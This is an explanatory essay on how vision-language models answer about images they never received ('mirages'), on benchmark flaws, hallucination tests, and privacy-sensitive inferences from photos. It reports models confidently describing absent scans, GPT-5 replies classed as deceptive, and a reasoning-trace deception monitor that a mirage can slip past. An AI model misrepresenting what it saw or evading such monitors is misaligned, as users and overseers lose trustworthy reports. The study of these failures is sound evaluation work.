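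The mirage rate is somewhat broader than its name implies. The judge is told to check whether a reply acknowledges that the image is missing, not whether it describes one, so an answer from general knowledge could count as a mirage.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports a much lower result. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions on scientific charts, and classed 9% of the replies from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 87% for its earlier model o3. During training, OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it could not complete a task, including tasks from which an image had been removed. The two studies used different questions, graders and settings, so both results can be right. Training may have reduced mirages mainly on questions similar to the training tasks.

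Academic groups have since trained open models in a similar way. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that pairs a question with its correct image, a blank image or an unrelated one, and rewards an answer only when the image is correct. Across ten base models, the rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models no longer produced mirages on blank images, but they sometimes accepted a wrong image of the right type, such as another patient's scan, and sometimes declined to answer when the image was correct.

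Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, left the model unchanged and checked its input. They used a separate copy of CLIP to measure how well the image matched the question, and withheld the answer when the match was poor. Without the check, 14 models had mirage rates of 57% to 75% on 19,004 samples. The check reduced the rate to 7.5%. The check can establish that a suitable image is present, but not that the model used it.

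### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues then ran ordinary benchmarks in the same way, leaving out the images without mentioning that they had done so. They call this mirage-mode. For each model and benchmark they calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when tested without images on six benchmarks. The benchmarks were MMMU-Pro, two video tests, and three medical or biological tests (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

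The paper also states that, in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them, but its own counts contain an exception. Gemini 3 Pro answered 758 of 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions (37.9%) correctly without images and scored 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points.

The most extreme result came from a model that could not process images. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark on chest X-rays. It then beat the frontier models on ReXVQA's held-out test questions and outscored human radiologists by more than 10% on average. Alibaba's Qwen team had released the base model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the test.

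This is strong evidence that ReXVQA's questions contain patterns that point to the answers. It is weak evidence about the skill of radiologists, who had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions beforehand. It also doesn't show that the frontier models ignored the X-rays, since they could have answered the same questions by interpreting the images.

Asadi and colleagues also compared mirage-mode with what they call guess-mode, in which the prompt states that the image is missing and asks for the best guess. GPT-5.1 did worse in guess-mode on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did better in mirage-mode in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. If the mode made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in a thousand.

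Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model in mirage-mode draws on hidden regularities in the benchmark that it does not use when it is told to guess. They also found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which fits this idea. But the guess-mode prompt also asked the model to explain its choice, so the two prompts differed in more than one respect, and they acknowledge that they have not identified the internal mechanism. A tester who tells the model that the image is missing, as Sorin and colleagues did, may get a baseline that is too low.

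### What follows from a high score without images

The case against image benchmarks can be set out as an argument in four steps:

1. A model answers many of a benchmark's questions correctly without the images.
2. If a model can answer a question without the image, its correct answer with the image is no evidence that it used the image.
3. Questions of this kind account for most of the model's score.
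4. Therefore, the score does not measure how well the model sees.

Step 1 needs a correction for luck. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among n options on the rest. Its accuracy a is then k + (1 − k)/n, which gives

k = (a − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% on MMMU-Pro with images. Without them it answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly, or 47.9%. If each question has four options, the scores corrected for guessing are 68% and 31%, so the images add 37 points, more than the 31 that the text supplies. If each question has ten options, the corrected scores are 73% and 42%, so the images add 31 points, less than the 42 that the text supplies.

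Asadi and colleagues describe the test they used as having four options, labelled A to D. MMMU-Pro has a four-option version with the same 1,730 questions, though Yue, Zheng and colleagues created it only for comparison. But Asadi and colleagues also refer to the models' "reported original accuracies", so the 76.0% may have come from a published result on the official ten-option version. If it did, and the 47.9% came from the four-option version, the corrected scores would be 73% and 31%, and the images would add 42 points. Either way, the images contribute more than the text.

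The same calculation can be done for every score without images that the paper reports as a count. The table assumes four answer options for MMMU-Pro and five for the other two benchmarks, based on the paper's description.

| Benchmark | Model | Corrected score without images | Points added by images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 30.6% | 37.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.8% | 24.5 |
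| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 26.2% | 48.5 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 29.8% | 27.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5% | 20.9 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 22.4% | 49.9 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 29.7% | 22.2 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.1% | 23.2 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 15.2% | 45.8 |

The images add more than the text supplies in four of the nine cases, including all three for Gemini 3 Pro. Step 3 therefore holds for some models and benchmarks but not others. The correction matters even more for VQA-RAD, because the study's version has only yes/no questions. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so a model with 75% accuracy could keep two-thirds of its score by guessing.

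Step 2 is true of a single answer, because one answer can't show how the model reached it. But a model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. For example, a model that knows the usual stages of a viral infection may still read them off the diagram. So a high score without images is not evidence that the model ignores images when it has them.

Whether a benchmark should reward the use of accompanying text depends on what it is meant to measure. Doctors use a patient's history as well as the scan, and Sorin and colleagues took GPT-4's results without pictures as a reminder of how much the history contributes. A test of diagnosis should reward using the history, but a test of vision should not, because the text then raises the score of a model that sees poorly. Asadi and colleagues reply that these benchmarks are meant to measure visual understanding, and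 that a model should ask for a missing image instead of answering. Both points are reasonable, but the second is about how models respond to a missing image, not how well they read one.

The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that a benchmark score without a no-image baseline does not show how much the images contributed. Asadi and colleagues say much the same in describing their study's limits, and they state explicitly that they are not claiming models never use images.

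The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus endorsed the study on his blog and went further, arguing in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* that jobs requiring visual understanding, such as architecture and film editing, are probably safe until entirely new techniques arrive. The study does not support this claim, because it did not measure how well models do such work when they have the images. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* takes the opposite view, that the results show a problem with the benchmarks rather than with the models' vision.

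The same post predicts that the problem will worsen as models gain knowledge and can answer more questions from the text alone. The two Google models in the table don't fit that prediction. On all three benchmarks, the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro without images and higher with them.

### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for repairing existing benchmarks. The tester first runs every model under comparison without images, then deletes each question that any of them got right. The models answer the remaining questions with images. The results for three models were:

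| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Much of the fall in scores may come from the deletion itself rather than from removing the help that the text gave. Suppose a question has four options and requires the image. If three models guess independently, the probability that all of them miss is 0.75³, or 42%, so B-Clean would delete 58% of the questions it is supposed to keep. Models often make the same wrong guesses, which would lower that figure, but the quarter of MMMU-Pro that survived probably still understates how many of its questions need the image.

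The deletion is also more likely to remove easy questions and those that a model's general knowledge happens to answer correctly. Questions with a wrong official answer are more likely to stay, because a knowledgeable model will be marked wrong on them. Scores would therefore fall even for a model that always made full use of the image.

The clearest case is MicroVQA, where GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random choice. But random choice is the wrong baseline for the cleaned test. B-Clean removed every question the model had earlier answered correctly, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero.

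The questions that B-Clean deleted also contained most of the evidence that GPT-5.1 used the images. With images, the model answered about 641 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly, 185 more than without them. About 148 of those extra correct answers (80%) were on deleted questions, and about 37 were on questions that B-Clean kept.

Asadi and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places in the ranking on two of the three benchmarks after cleaning. Both changes are small. The two models are about five questions apart on the cleaned MMMU-Pro. On MedXpertQA-MM they were eight questions apart before cleaning and ten after. Gemini 3 Pro came first throughout.

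The paper warns against reading B-Clean scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't included in the procedure. For most purposes it is simpler to keep all the questions and publish the scores with and without images side by side, a kind of comparison the paper also recommends.

### Removed image tokens and covered objects

Other researchers have degraded the image in steps to find out how much of it a model needs. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, mainly on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions such as whether a photograph contains a baseball glove. They deleted image tokens at random before the tokens reached the language model. With three-quarters of the tokens gone, the accuracy of two smaller models, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, fell by only about 3%.

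The models needed some image to do well on POPE. Without one, six of the seven scored 50% or 51%, which is chance, and the seventh scored 57%. When the researchers blackened three-quarters of the picture, accuracy was between 76% and 81%. POPE thus differs greatly from MicroVQA and ReXVQA, because its text contains almost no clues to the answers.

The result for deleted tokens is less surprising than it first seems, because a model can lose most of the tokens and still have rough information about the whole picture. In LLaVA-1.5, keeping a quarter of the 576 tokens leaves 144 scattered across the picture, and a large object covers many patches. Lan and colleagues point out that the vision encoder has also mixed information between patches by that stage.

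Lan and colleagues also covered the object in question, in photographs that contained it. When they blacked out the object along its exact outline, Qwen3-VL-32B still reported it 90% of the time, down from 96%. When they covered the whole rectangle around it, the model reported it 74% of the time. They conclude that models rely on the surrounding scene. This is plausible, but blacking out the exact outline also leaves a silhouette, and a dog-shaped black patch on a lawn is still good evidence of a dog. The rectangle is the better test because it hides the outline too.

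With "unknown" added as a third option, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 3 12B chose it about 80% of the time when the image was buried in heavy noise. Oddly, they never chose it when there was no image.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this with training in *Learning to Look*. They give a model one crop of an image, along with the position of each patch in the full picture, and ask it which region it can see. Before this training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.18 on a scale where 1 means the predicted region perfectly matches the true one. Training raised the score to 0.74. When the researchers replaced every image token with an empty placeholder, the trained model was also much less likely to claim that an object was present.

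### Looking for mirages inside the model

The tests so far compare a model's outputs. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open models for signs that an answer did not depend on the image, even when the image was present. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a model's behaviour from its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing its input).

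To train a probe, the researchers needed examples of answers that did and did not use the image. They labelled an answer mirage-like if, without the image, the model gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if it said it could not answer. To keep the probe from relying on the topic, they paired reworded versions of the same question that led to different labels.

Simple probes reached accuracies of up to 75% in the models' main processing stream, where guessing would give about 50%. Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image reached 97%. A classifier given only the words of the answer did worse than the simple probes on the paired examples. Accuracy was highest on VQA-RAD, whose short questions give few clues to the answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text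 alone and another in which it builds an internal picture of something it has not seen. If so, removing clues from the text would prevent only the first kind.

The labels are the main weakness, because a model that used the image can still count as mirage-like. If an X-ray shows exactly what the question suggests, the model would give the same answer with and without it. The 97% also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers averaged many of the activations over the words of the answer, and two nearly identical answers will produce similar activations. The difference probe may therefore be detecting the same similarity that defined the label. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their results as correlational and the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis. Testing that hypothesis would require changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes too.

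### Visual details in a reasoning trace

Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers and users read this text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, to find out how a model reached its conclusion. A trace that mentions a shadow on the left lung seems to show that the model examined the lung in the image.

A reasoning trace that describes the image does not show that the model used it, because the model produces the trace like any other text, one likely token after another. The question alone can make the model likely to mention a shadow on the lung. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable differences between the visual descriptions models wrote with images and those they wrote without them. Their ReXVQA model, which could take only text as input, also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

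How much a visual detail proves depends on how likely the model would be to write it anyway:

strength of evidence = P(detail in trace | model used the image) / P(detail in trace | model did not)

If, for illustration, a model wrote "no fluid around the lungs" in 90% of traces when it used a normal X-ray and in 80% when it had no X-ray, the ratio would be about 1.1, and the phrase would be almost no evidence that the model used the image. A correct number plate is strong evidence that the model read it, because the model has almost no chance of guessing all the characters. But someone has to check the trace against the photograph, because an invented plate, such as Gemini 3 Pro's BYR 3342, looks just as precise as a real reading.

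This limits what a person or another model can learn by monitoring traces alone. OpenAI uses an automated monitor to search reasoning traces for deception, which it defines as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. In OpenAI's tests, 81% of the monitor's alarms were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. A mirage can pass such a check if the trace and the answer describe the same non-existent scan, because the answer then matches the reasoning.

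The monitor needs information from outside the trace, including at least a record of whether an image reached the model and ideally the image itself. For important decisions, the software can also run the question again without the image and compare the two outputs. If the answer and the description barely change, the trace gives no reason to think that the model used the image. Asadi and colleagues report that a companion study used such comparisons, along with other cross-checks, in a heart-imaging system and reduced its mirage rate to zero.

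## Errors in what models report seeing

A model can use an image and still misreport what it shows. A visual hallucination, unlike a mirage, is a statement about a supplied image that the image contradicts or does not show.

The definition covers the answer and leaves open how the mistake arose. Suppose a user photographs a café's blackboard, which lists gazpacho at £6, lentil salad at £8 and tea at £2. A model answering questions about it could make at least four kinds of mistake:

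- It lists an omelette among the dishes. Nothing on the board resembles the word, so this is a visual hallucination in its plainest form.
- It gives the price of the salad as £3. If the encoder lost the digit, so that no image token distinguishes an 8 from a 3, this is a perception failure.
- It reads the prices correctly but answers that gazpacho and tea cost £9 together. This is a reasoning error.
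- It reads the word "gazpacho" correctly but describes the soup as hot. This is a knowledge error, because people eat gazpacho cold.

The wrong price contradicts the board, so it is a visual hallucination as well as a perception failure. A perception failure does not always produce a hallucination, because the model could reply that the price is illegible. Wu and colleagues recorded a case where it did, when they asked GPT-4V to copy out the text from a picture of a Chinese exam question about dehydration in mammals. GPT-4V returned fluent text that was not in the picture, a question about converting units of length and money with four options.

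Reading images more accurately would not prevent the wrong total or the hot soup. A user who sees only the answer often can't tell which kind of mistake the model made, because a guessed price looks the same as a misread one.

### What blind users and red-teamers found in 2023

Some of the first reports of such errors came from blind and low-vision people who tested Be My AI, a tool that uses GPT-4V to describe photographs taken with a phone. According to OpenAI, one tester complained that the model had "very confidently" described a menu item that did not exist. Many of these testers were using the tool because they could not check a menu by sight.

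The same account reports that hallucinations became rarer and less severe during the test, but it gives no error rate. By September 2023 the testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day, so a 1% error rate would have meant about 250 wrong descriptions a day. Be My Eyes warned the testers not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. They could switch to a human volunteer to check an answer.

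OpenAI's red-teamers found further errors in specialist images. In a scientific diagram, GPT-4V merged two neighbouring labels, "multipotent hematopoietic stem cell" and "self-renewing division", into a term that does not exist. It sometimes missed words, characters and mathematical symbols, or could not tell where things were or what the colours in a figure stood for.

Doctors view a medical scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image shows the left side of the body. GPT-4V did not apply this convention reliably. A model can locate a tumour correctly in the image and still assign it to the wrong side of the patient, which would be a knowledge error by the definitions above. GPT-4V also gave both right and wrong answers to the same question about a scan.

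In another test, red-teamers showed GPT-4V the flags of two American states and asked which state to move to. It favoured the state whose flag came first. This shows that an irrelevant feature of the input can change the model's advice, though the model may have read both flags correctly.

Chosen examples like these do not show how often the errors happen.

### Counting invented objects

An older measure, CHAIR, counts the objects in a model's caption that are not in the picture:

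CHAIR = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that hallucination scores depended heavily on the wording of the request. LLaVA scored 10.5% when asked for "a short caption" and 18.8% when asked for "a brief description". The second request produced longer captions, which gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

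They therefore proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), the yes/no test that Lan and colleagues later used. The standard test uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a large collection in which people have labeled everyday objects. Each photograph comes with six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The test has three versions, which differ in how difficult the absent objects are. The random version uses randomly chosen objects, the popular version uses the most common objects in the whole collection, and the adversarial version uses objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph.

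Four counts describe the results. True positives (TP) are present objects that the model reports, and false negatives (FN) are present objects that it denies. False positives (FP) are absent objects that it reports, and true negatives (TN) are absent objects that it denies. Then

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

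A model that answers "yes" to all 3,000 questions gets 1,500 true positives and 1,500 false positives. Its accuracy and precision are 50% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 score is 67%. One of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial versions. LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time in every version.

F1 is the main metric in the paper, but it is a poor one for this purpose. A model that always answers "no" also has 50% accuracy, and its F1 is zero, although it never invents an object. The share of absent objects that the model reports as present is more direct:

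false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

The published figures are enough to calculate how often a model reported an object that was absent. For InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, the rate was 16% in the random version, 31% in the popular version and 45% in the adversarial version, where the absent objects were ones that usually accompany the visible ones.

Li and colleagues trace this to training data. Developers built much of these models' instruction-tuning data from MSCOCO itself, where some objects are far more common than others. For the four models examined, about half the objects a model invented in a picture were among the ten most common in MSCOCO. This is a correlation, but it fits the rise in errors from the random version to the adversarial one.

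The paper also presents POPE as more stable than CHAIR, because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% under four wordings of the question. This is weak evidence, since a model that nearly always answers "yes" will score about 67% with any wording.

Researchers still use POPE. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which proposes a new training method, treats higher POPE accuracy as a sign of fewer hallucinations, but accuracy also rises when a model stops overlooking objects that are there. POPE's questions cover only whether objects are present, so a high score is no evidence that a model can read prices, count people or tell left from right.

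### Edited pictures

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model changes its answer when the picture changes. It has 1,129 yes/no questions on 346 images, including charts, maps, posters and optical illusions. People edited 181 of the images to change the correct answer. In one case, they swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map, and GPT-4V still answered as if Delaware were the farthest north.

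The benchmark's strictest measure gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the picture. This matters because a model that ignores the edit can still answer correctly for the original.

| | GPT-4V | LLaVA-1.5 | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, counted singly | 67.6% | 47.1% | 46.0% |
| Questions right for every version of the picture | 31.4% | 9.5% | 15.6% |
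| Questions on edited images | 38.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% |

GPT-4V's overall score looks respectable, but on the edited images it did no better than random answers.

Guan and colleagues divide the failures into language hallucination, where the model answers from stored knowledge regardless of the picture, and visual illusion, where it misreads the picture. They attributed 22% of GPT-4V's failures to language hallucination and 46% to visual illusion, and classed the remaining 32% as mixed or uncertain.

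The method uses only the model's answers to distinguish language hallucination from visual illusion. If a model is right about the original picture and gives the same answer for the edited one, the failure counts as language hallucination. But a model that fails to detect a small edit will also repeat its answer. The method also has no category for reasoning errors, so it probably counts some mistakes in arithmetic or logic on correctly read charts as visual illusions. The percentages are best taken as a rough sign that both causes matter.

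### Tests of simple perception

Other researchers looked for questions so easy that only a failure of vision could explain a wrong answer. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced one such test, MMVP, with 150 pairs of photographs. The researchers chose pairs that CLIP's encoder represents almost identically but that DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without text, represents very differently. They then wrote a question about a visible difference, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

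A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both photographs, so random guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. GPT-4V and Gemini beat chance, though GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people, and every other model scored below 25%. A model can score below chance if it cannot distinguish the two photographs, because it then tends to give the same answer for both, which is right for only one of them and earns no credit.

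The paper attributes these errors to the image encoder. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP as their encoder, did worst on the kinds of visual detail that CLIP also confused. Larger versions of CLIP did better on only two of the nine kinds, colour and the state of an object. When the researchers mixed the output of another encoder, DINOv2, with CLIP's in LLaVA, the model perceived details better but followed instructions less well.

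The MMVP results are good evidence about models that use CLIP. But MMVP uses photographs chosen because CLIP confuses them, so a model's score does not estimate how often it misreads an ordinary picture.

BLINK, another test from 2024, collects tasks that people can do at a glance. *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) describes several, including fitting a jigsaw piece, judging which of two points is nearer, comparing the darkness of two surfaces and telling a photograph from an AI-generated image. Many of these depend on properties that captions rarely mention, so general knowledge helps less.

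The simplest pictures of all are in BlindTest, by Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*. It consists of computer drawings of lines, circles, squares and letters. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Task | Random guessing | Average of four models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines (0, 1 or 2) | 33% | 57% | 75% |
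| Decide whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 87% | 94% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count nested squares | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
| Count the coloured paths between two stations | 33% | 49% | 58% |

The average over all tasks was 58%, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 78%. The paper's expected human score of 100% is plausible but was not measured. GPT-4o had beaten Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established benchmarks but did worse here, so those benchmarks had not measured this skill.

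Most models did much better when the researchers put more space between the shapes, and some came close to 100%. The models therefore struggled with shapes that touch, overlap or lie close together. Longer reasoning did not help. The better of two models that reason at length before answering scored 71.6%, compared with 72.8% for a model that does not.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues then checked where the information was lost. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoders in two small open models, and it solved the two-circle and line-crossing tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. The encoders had preserved the detail, but the language models did not use it to answer correctly.

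These were therefore not strictly perception failures like the one in the menu example, where the encoder loses the digit. The two studies can both be right, because MMVP uses photographs that CLIP confuses and BlindTest uses drawings that the tested encoders could tell apart. When the encoder loses a detail, the model needs a better encoder or higher resolution. If the detail is preserved but goes unused, the language model or the layer connecting it to the encoder needs more training. The classifier experiment covered only two tasks and two small models, so we can't conclude from it what went wrong in GPT-4o.

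### Radiology exams

*Vision-based ChatGPT Shows Deficits Interpreting Radiologic Images* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a test of GPT-4V on 377 retired questions from an exam for trainee radiologists. The model answered 159 of 195 text-only questions correctly (81.5%) but only 87 of 182 questions with an image (47.8%).

The 34-point gap between questions with and without images is too large to be due to chance, but the questions with images may have been harder in other ways. Measuring how much GPT-4V gained from the scans would require testing it on the same 182 questions without them. Its accuracy also varied by field, from about 69% on chest images to two correct answers out of ten in nuclear medicine.

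Asking GPT-4V to reason step by step raised its accuracy on text questions by 8.9 points over the original prompt, but the researchers found no evidence that any prompt worked better than another on image questions. With one basic prompt, the model declined to answer 120 questions, most of which included an image.

Chad Klochko, the radiologist who led the research team, was most concerned about correct diagnoses that rested on wrong readings of the image. In one example, GPT-4V chose the correct answer even though it did not mention an obvious growth on the left adrenal gland and described a growth in the liver that was not there. GPT-4V would get credit for this answer on an exam, but a doctor who relied on its description would look for disease in the wrong organ.

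Newer models score well on medical questions with images. For example, including the images roughly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on MedXpertQA-MM. MedXpertQA-MM is a different test from the radiology exam, so the result does not directly measure progress since GPT-4V. It also shares the exam's main weakness of grading only the chosen option. Specialists would have to check each finding a current model reports, including which side of the body it is on, to determine whether the model is reliable enough to describe scans.

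### Improvements and remaining errors by 2026

Current models handle detailed figures and screens well. Even without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 got about four in five tasks right on both FigQA and ScreenSpot-Pro, which would be hard for a model that often merged labels or lost track of positions. These errors have become less common, but the model still failed about one in five tasks on each test, so the problem is not solved.

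The answer is less clear for the BlindTest tasks, because that study tested models from 2024 and its results do not describe Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. *BLINK-Twice* (2025), a later benchmark of perception and reasoning, still found that models often interpreted images superficially. Step-by-step reasoning helped somewhat, but models that reason in words still depended on their initial perception of the image. A model that has misread the salad's price as £3 will get the bill's total wrong even if it adds correctly.

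Models sometimes report what they strongly expect to see instead of what the image shows, and this is the best-documented problem that remains. In Lan and colleagues' tests, for example, Qwen3-VL-32B still reported objects that had been covered. Optical illusions also expose this problem. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal to people because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Sun and colleagues in which models correctly answered that the circles were equal. The models gave the same answer when Sun and colleagues made one circle larger. They had apparently recognised a famous illusion and recalled the textbook answer.

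Zha and colleagues entered a competition to correct this without retraining a model. Using Claude Opus 4.6, they reached 90.48% accuracy on 630 pictures, some original and some altered, but they gave the model a lot of help. For circles, a program cut out the two targets, mirrored one and laid it over the other, so that any difference in size appeared as a ring around the edge. For lines that pass behind a bar, it calculated and drew the continuation of the visible part. The prompts named the illusion and explained what to look for, and the final answer was the majority of five attempts. The result is evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 can judge a picture correctly after software has removed most of the illusion, but it does not measure the model's unaided vision.

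Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, extended the idea from famous illusions to new pictures that defy common sense, such as a black banana, a burning ice cube and a cat taller than buildings. GPT-4.1 wrote the captions and questions, an image generator drew the pictures, and five people checked the results. The benchmark, ContraSense, has 4,698 samples. Each picture has six multiple-choice questions about the objects, their colour, number and relation, and what is odd about the scene.

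People scored 96.04% on the unusual pictures. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 60.03%, compared with 86.08% on a similar set of ordinary pictures. GPT-4o fell from 85.44% on the ordinary pictures to 52.11% on the unusual ones, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 91.95% to 54.02%. GPT-4.1 did worst on scenes in which an object's state or use made no sense, such as burning ice, scoring 45%.

These scores are lower than the share of questions the models got right. For each picture, the metric takes the worst result among the six questions, so a single mistake costs the whole picture. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, then

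score = p⁶

On these assumptions, GPT-4.1's score of 60.03% on the odd pictures corresponds to answering about 92% of individual questions correctly, and its 86.08% on the ordinary pictures to about 97.5%. It therefore made roughly three times as many mistakes per question on the odd pictures.

Part of that difference probably comes from the questions, because the ordinary set was easier even for a model that could not see. When Lin and colleagues replaced the pictures with random noise and repeated one of the six questions, models still answered it correctly more than 95% of the time on average on the ordinary set, because common sense was enough. They did much worse on ContraSense. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, which may also have given it an advantage over the other models.

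The gap between people and models is too large for these details to explain, but the study measured it in older systems. The other commercial models it tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer models had replaced all three by late 2026.

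## What models infer about people and places from photographs

A correct answer about a photograph can also do harm. If a model names a stranger on a train or identifies the street in the background of a selfie, the person in the picture loses some privacy, usually without being asked. OpenAI therefore tested what GPT-4V would say about people and places separately from how well it read images in general.

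### Four kinds of inference

- Identification is saying who someone is. OpenAI also includes judging whether two photographs show the same person.
- Trait attribution is assigning someone an age, race or gender from their appearance.
- An ungrounded inference is a conclusion that neither the image nor the text supports. OpenAI's examples are "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?", asked about a photograph of a person.
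- Geolocation is working out from a photograph's contents where the photographer stood.

An ungrounded inference can be true by luck, as when a model calls a woman in a plain office a lawyer and she is one. Photographs also vary in how strongly they support an inference. Someone in a firefighter's uniform beside a fire engine, for example, is very likely a firefighter.

The boundary between a sensitive trait and an ungrounded inference also depends on the kind of input. For voices, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) classifies a conclusion about a speaker as ungrounded if the audio alone could not determine it, and as a sensitive trait if the audio plausibly could. Race is therefore ungrounded and accent is a sensitive trait, although OpenAI had listed race as a trait for photographs.

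Some everyday requests fall near these boundaries. Suppose a photograph shows a woman wearing a badge that says "Dr Okafor". A model can read the badge without face recognition, and the image fully supports the statement "the badge says Dr Okafor". "This is Dr Okafor" also assumes that the badge belongs to her. Similarly, OpenAI's 2024 rule for voices allows GPT-4o to name a speaker if the content of the recording explicitly identifies them, but not from the sound of their voice.

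A model names a famous person in a photograph using knowledge from training, much as it names the Eiffel Tower, so a correct identification can be grounded. The objection to naming people is about privacy, and a head of government has a weaker claim to anonymity in public than a passer-by. However, a rule that allows only famous faces to be named is awkward to apply, because the system must try to recognise every face to find out which ones are famous.

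A blind user who asks what a friend looks like already knows who the friend is. The model can describe hair, glasses and a smile without identifying anyone. But a useful description soon includes apparent age or gender, and a model that says "she looks pleased to see you" is inferring a state of mind from an expression.

A holiday photograph may include a street sign that reads "High Street". A model can transcribe the sign, but many towns have a High Street, so it needs other clues to identify the town. How much the location matters depends on the scene. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) applies contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its context. By that standard, a model might give the exact location of a public landmark but a vaguer one for a private home, even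 when the user asks the same question.

### The dispute over faces in 2023

Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, was an early user of GPT-4's image input through Be My Eyes. In a July 2023 New York Times story, which the Deccan Herald reprinted, he described using it to tell shampoo from conditioner in a hotel bathroom. He also used it on a social-media picture whose caption mentioned only a happy-looking woman with blond hair. The model added that she was taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and he could ask about her shoes.

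Then the app stopped describing faces and told Mosen it had obscured them for privacy. He was disappointed and felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

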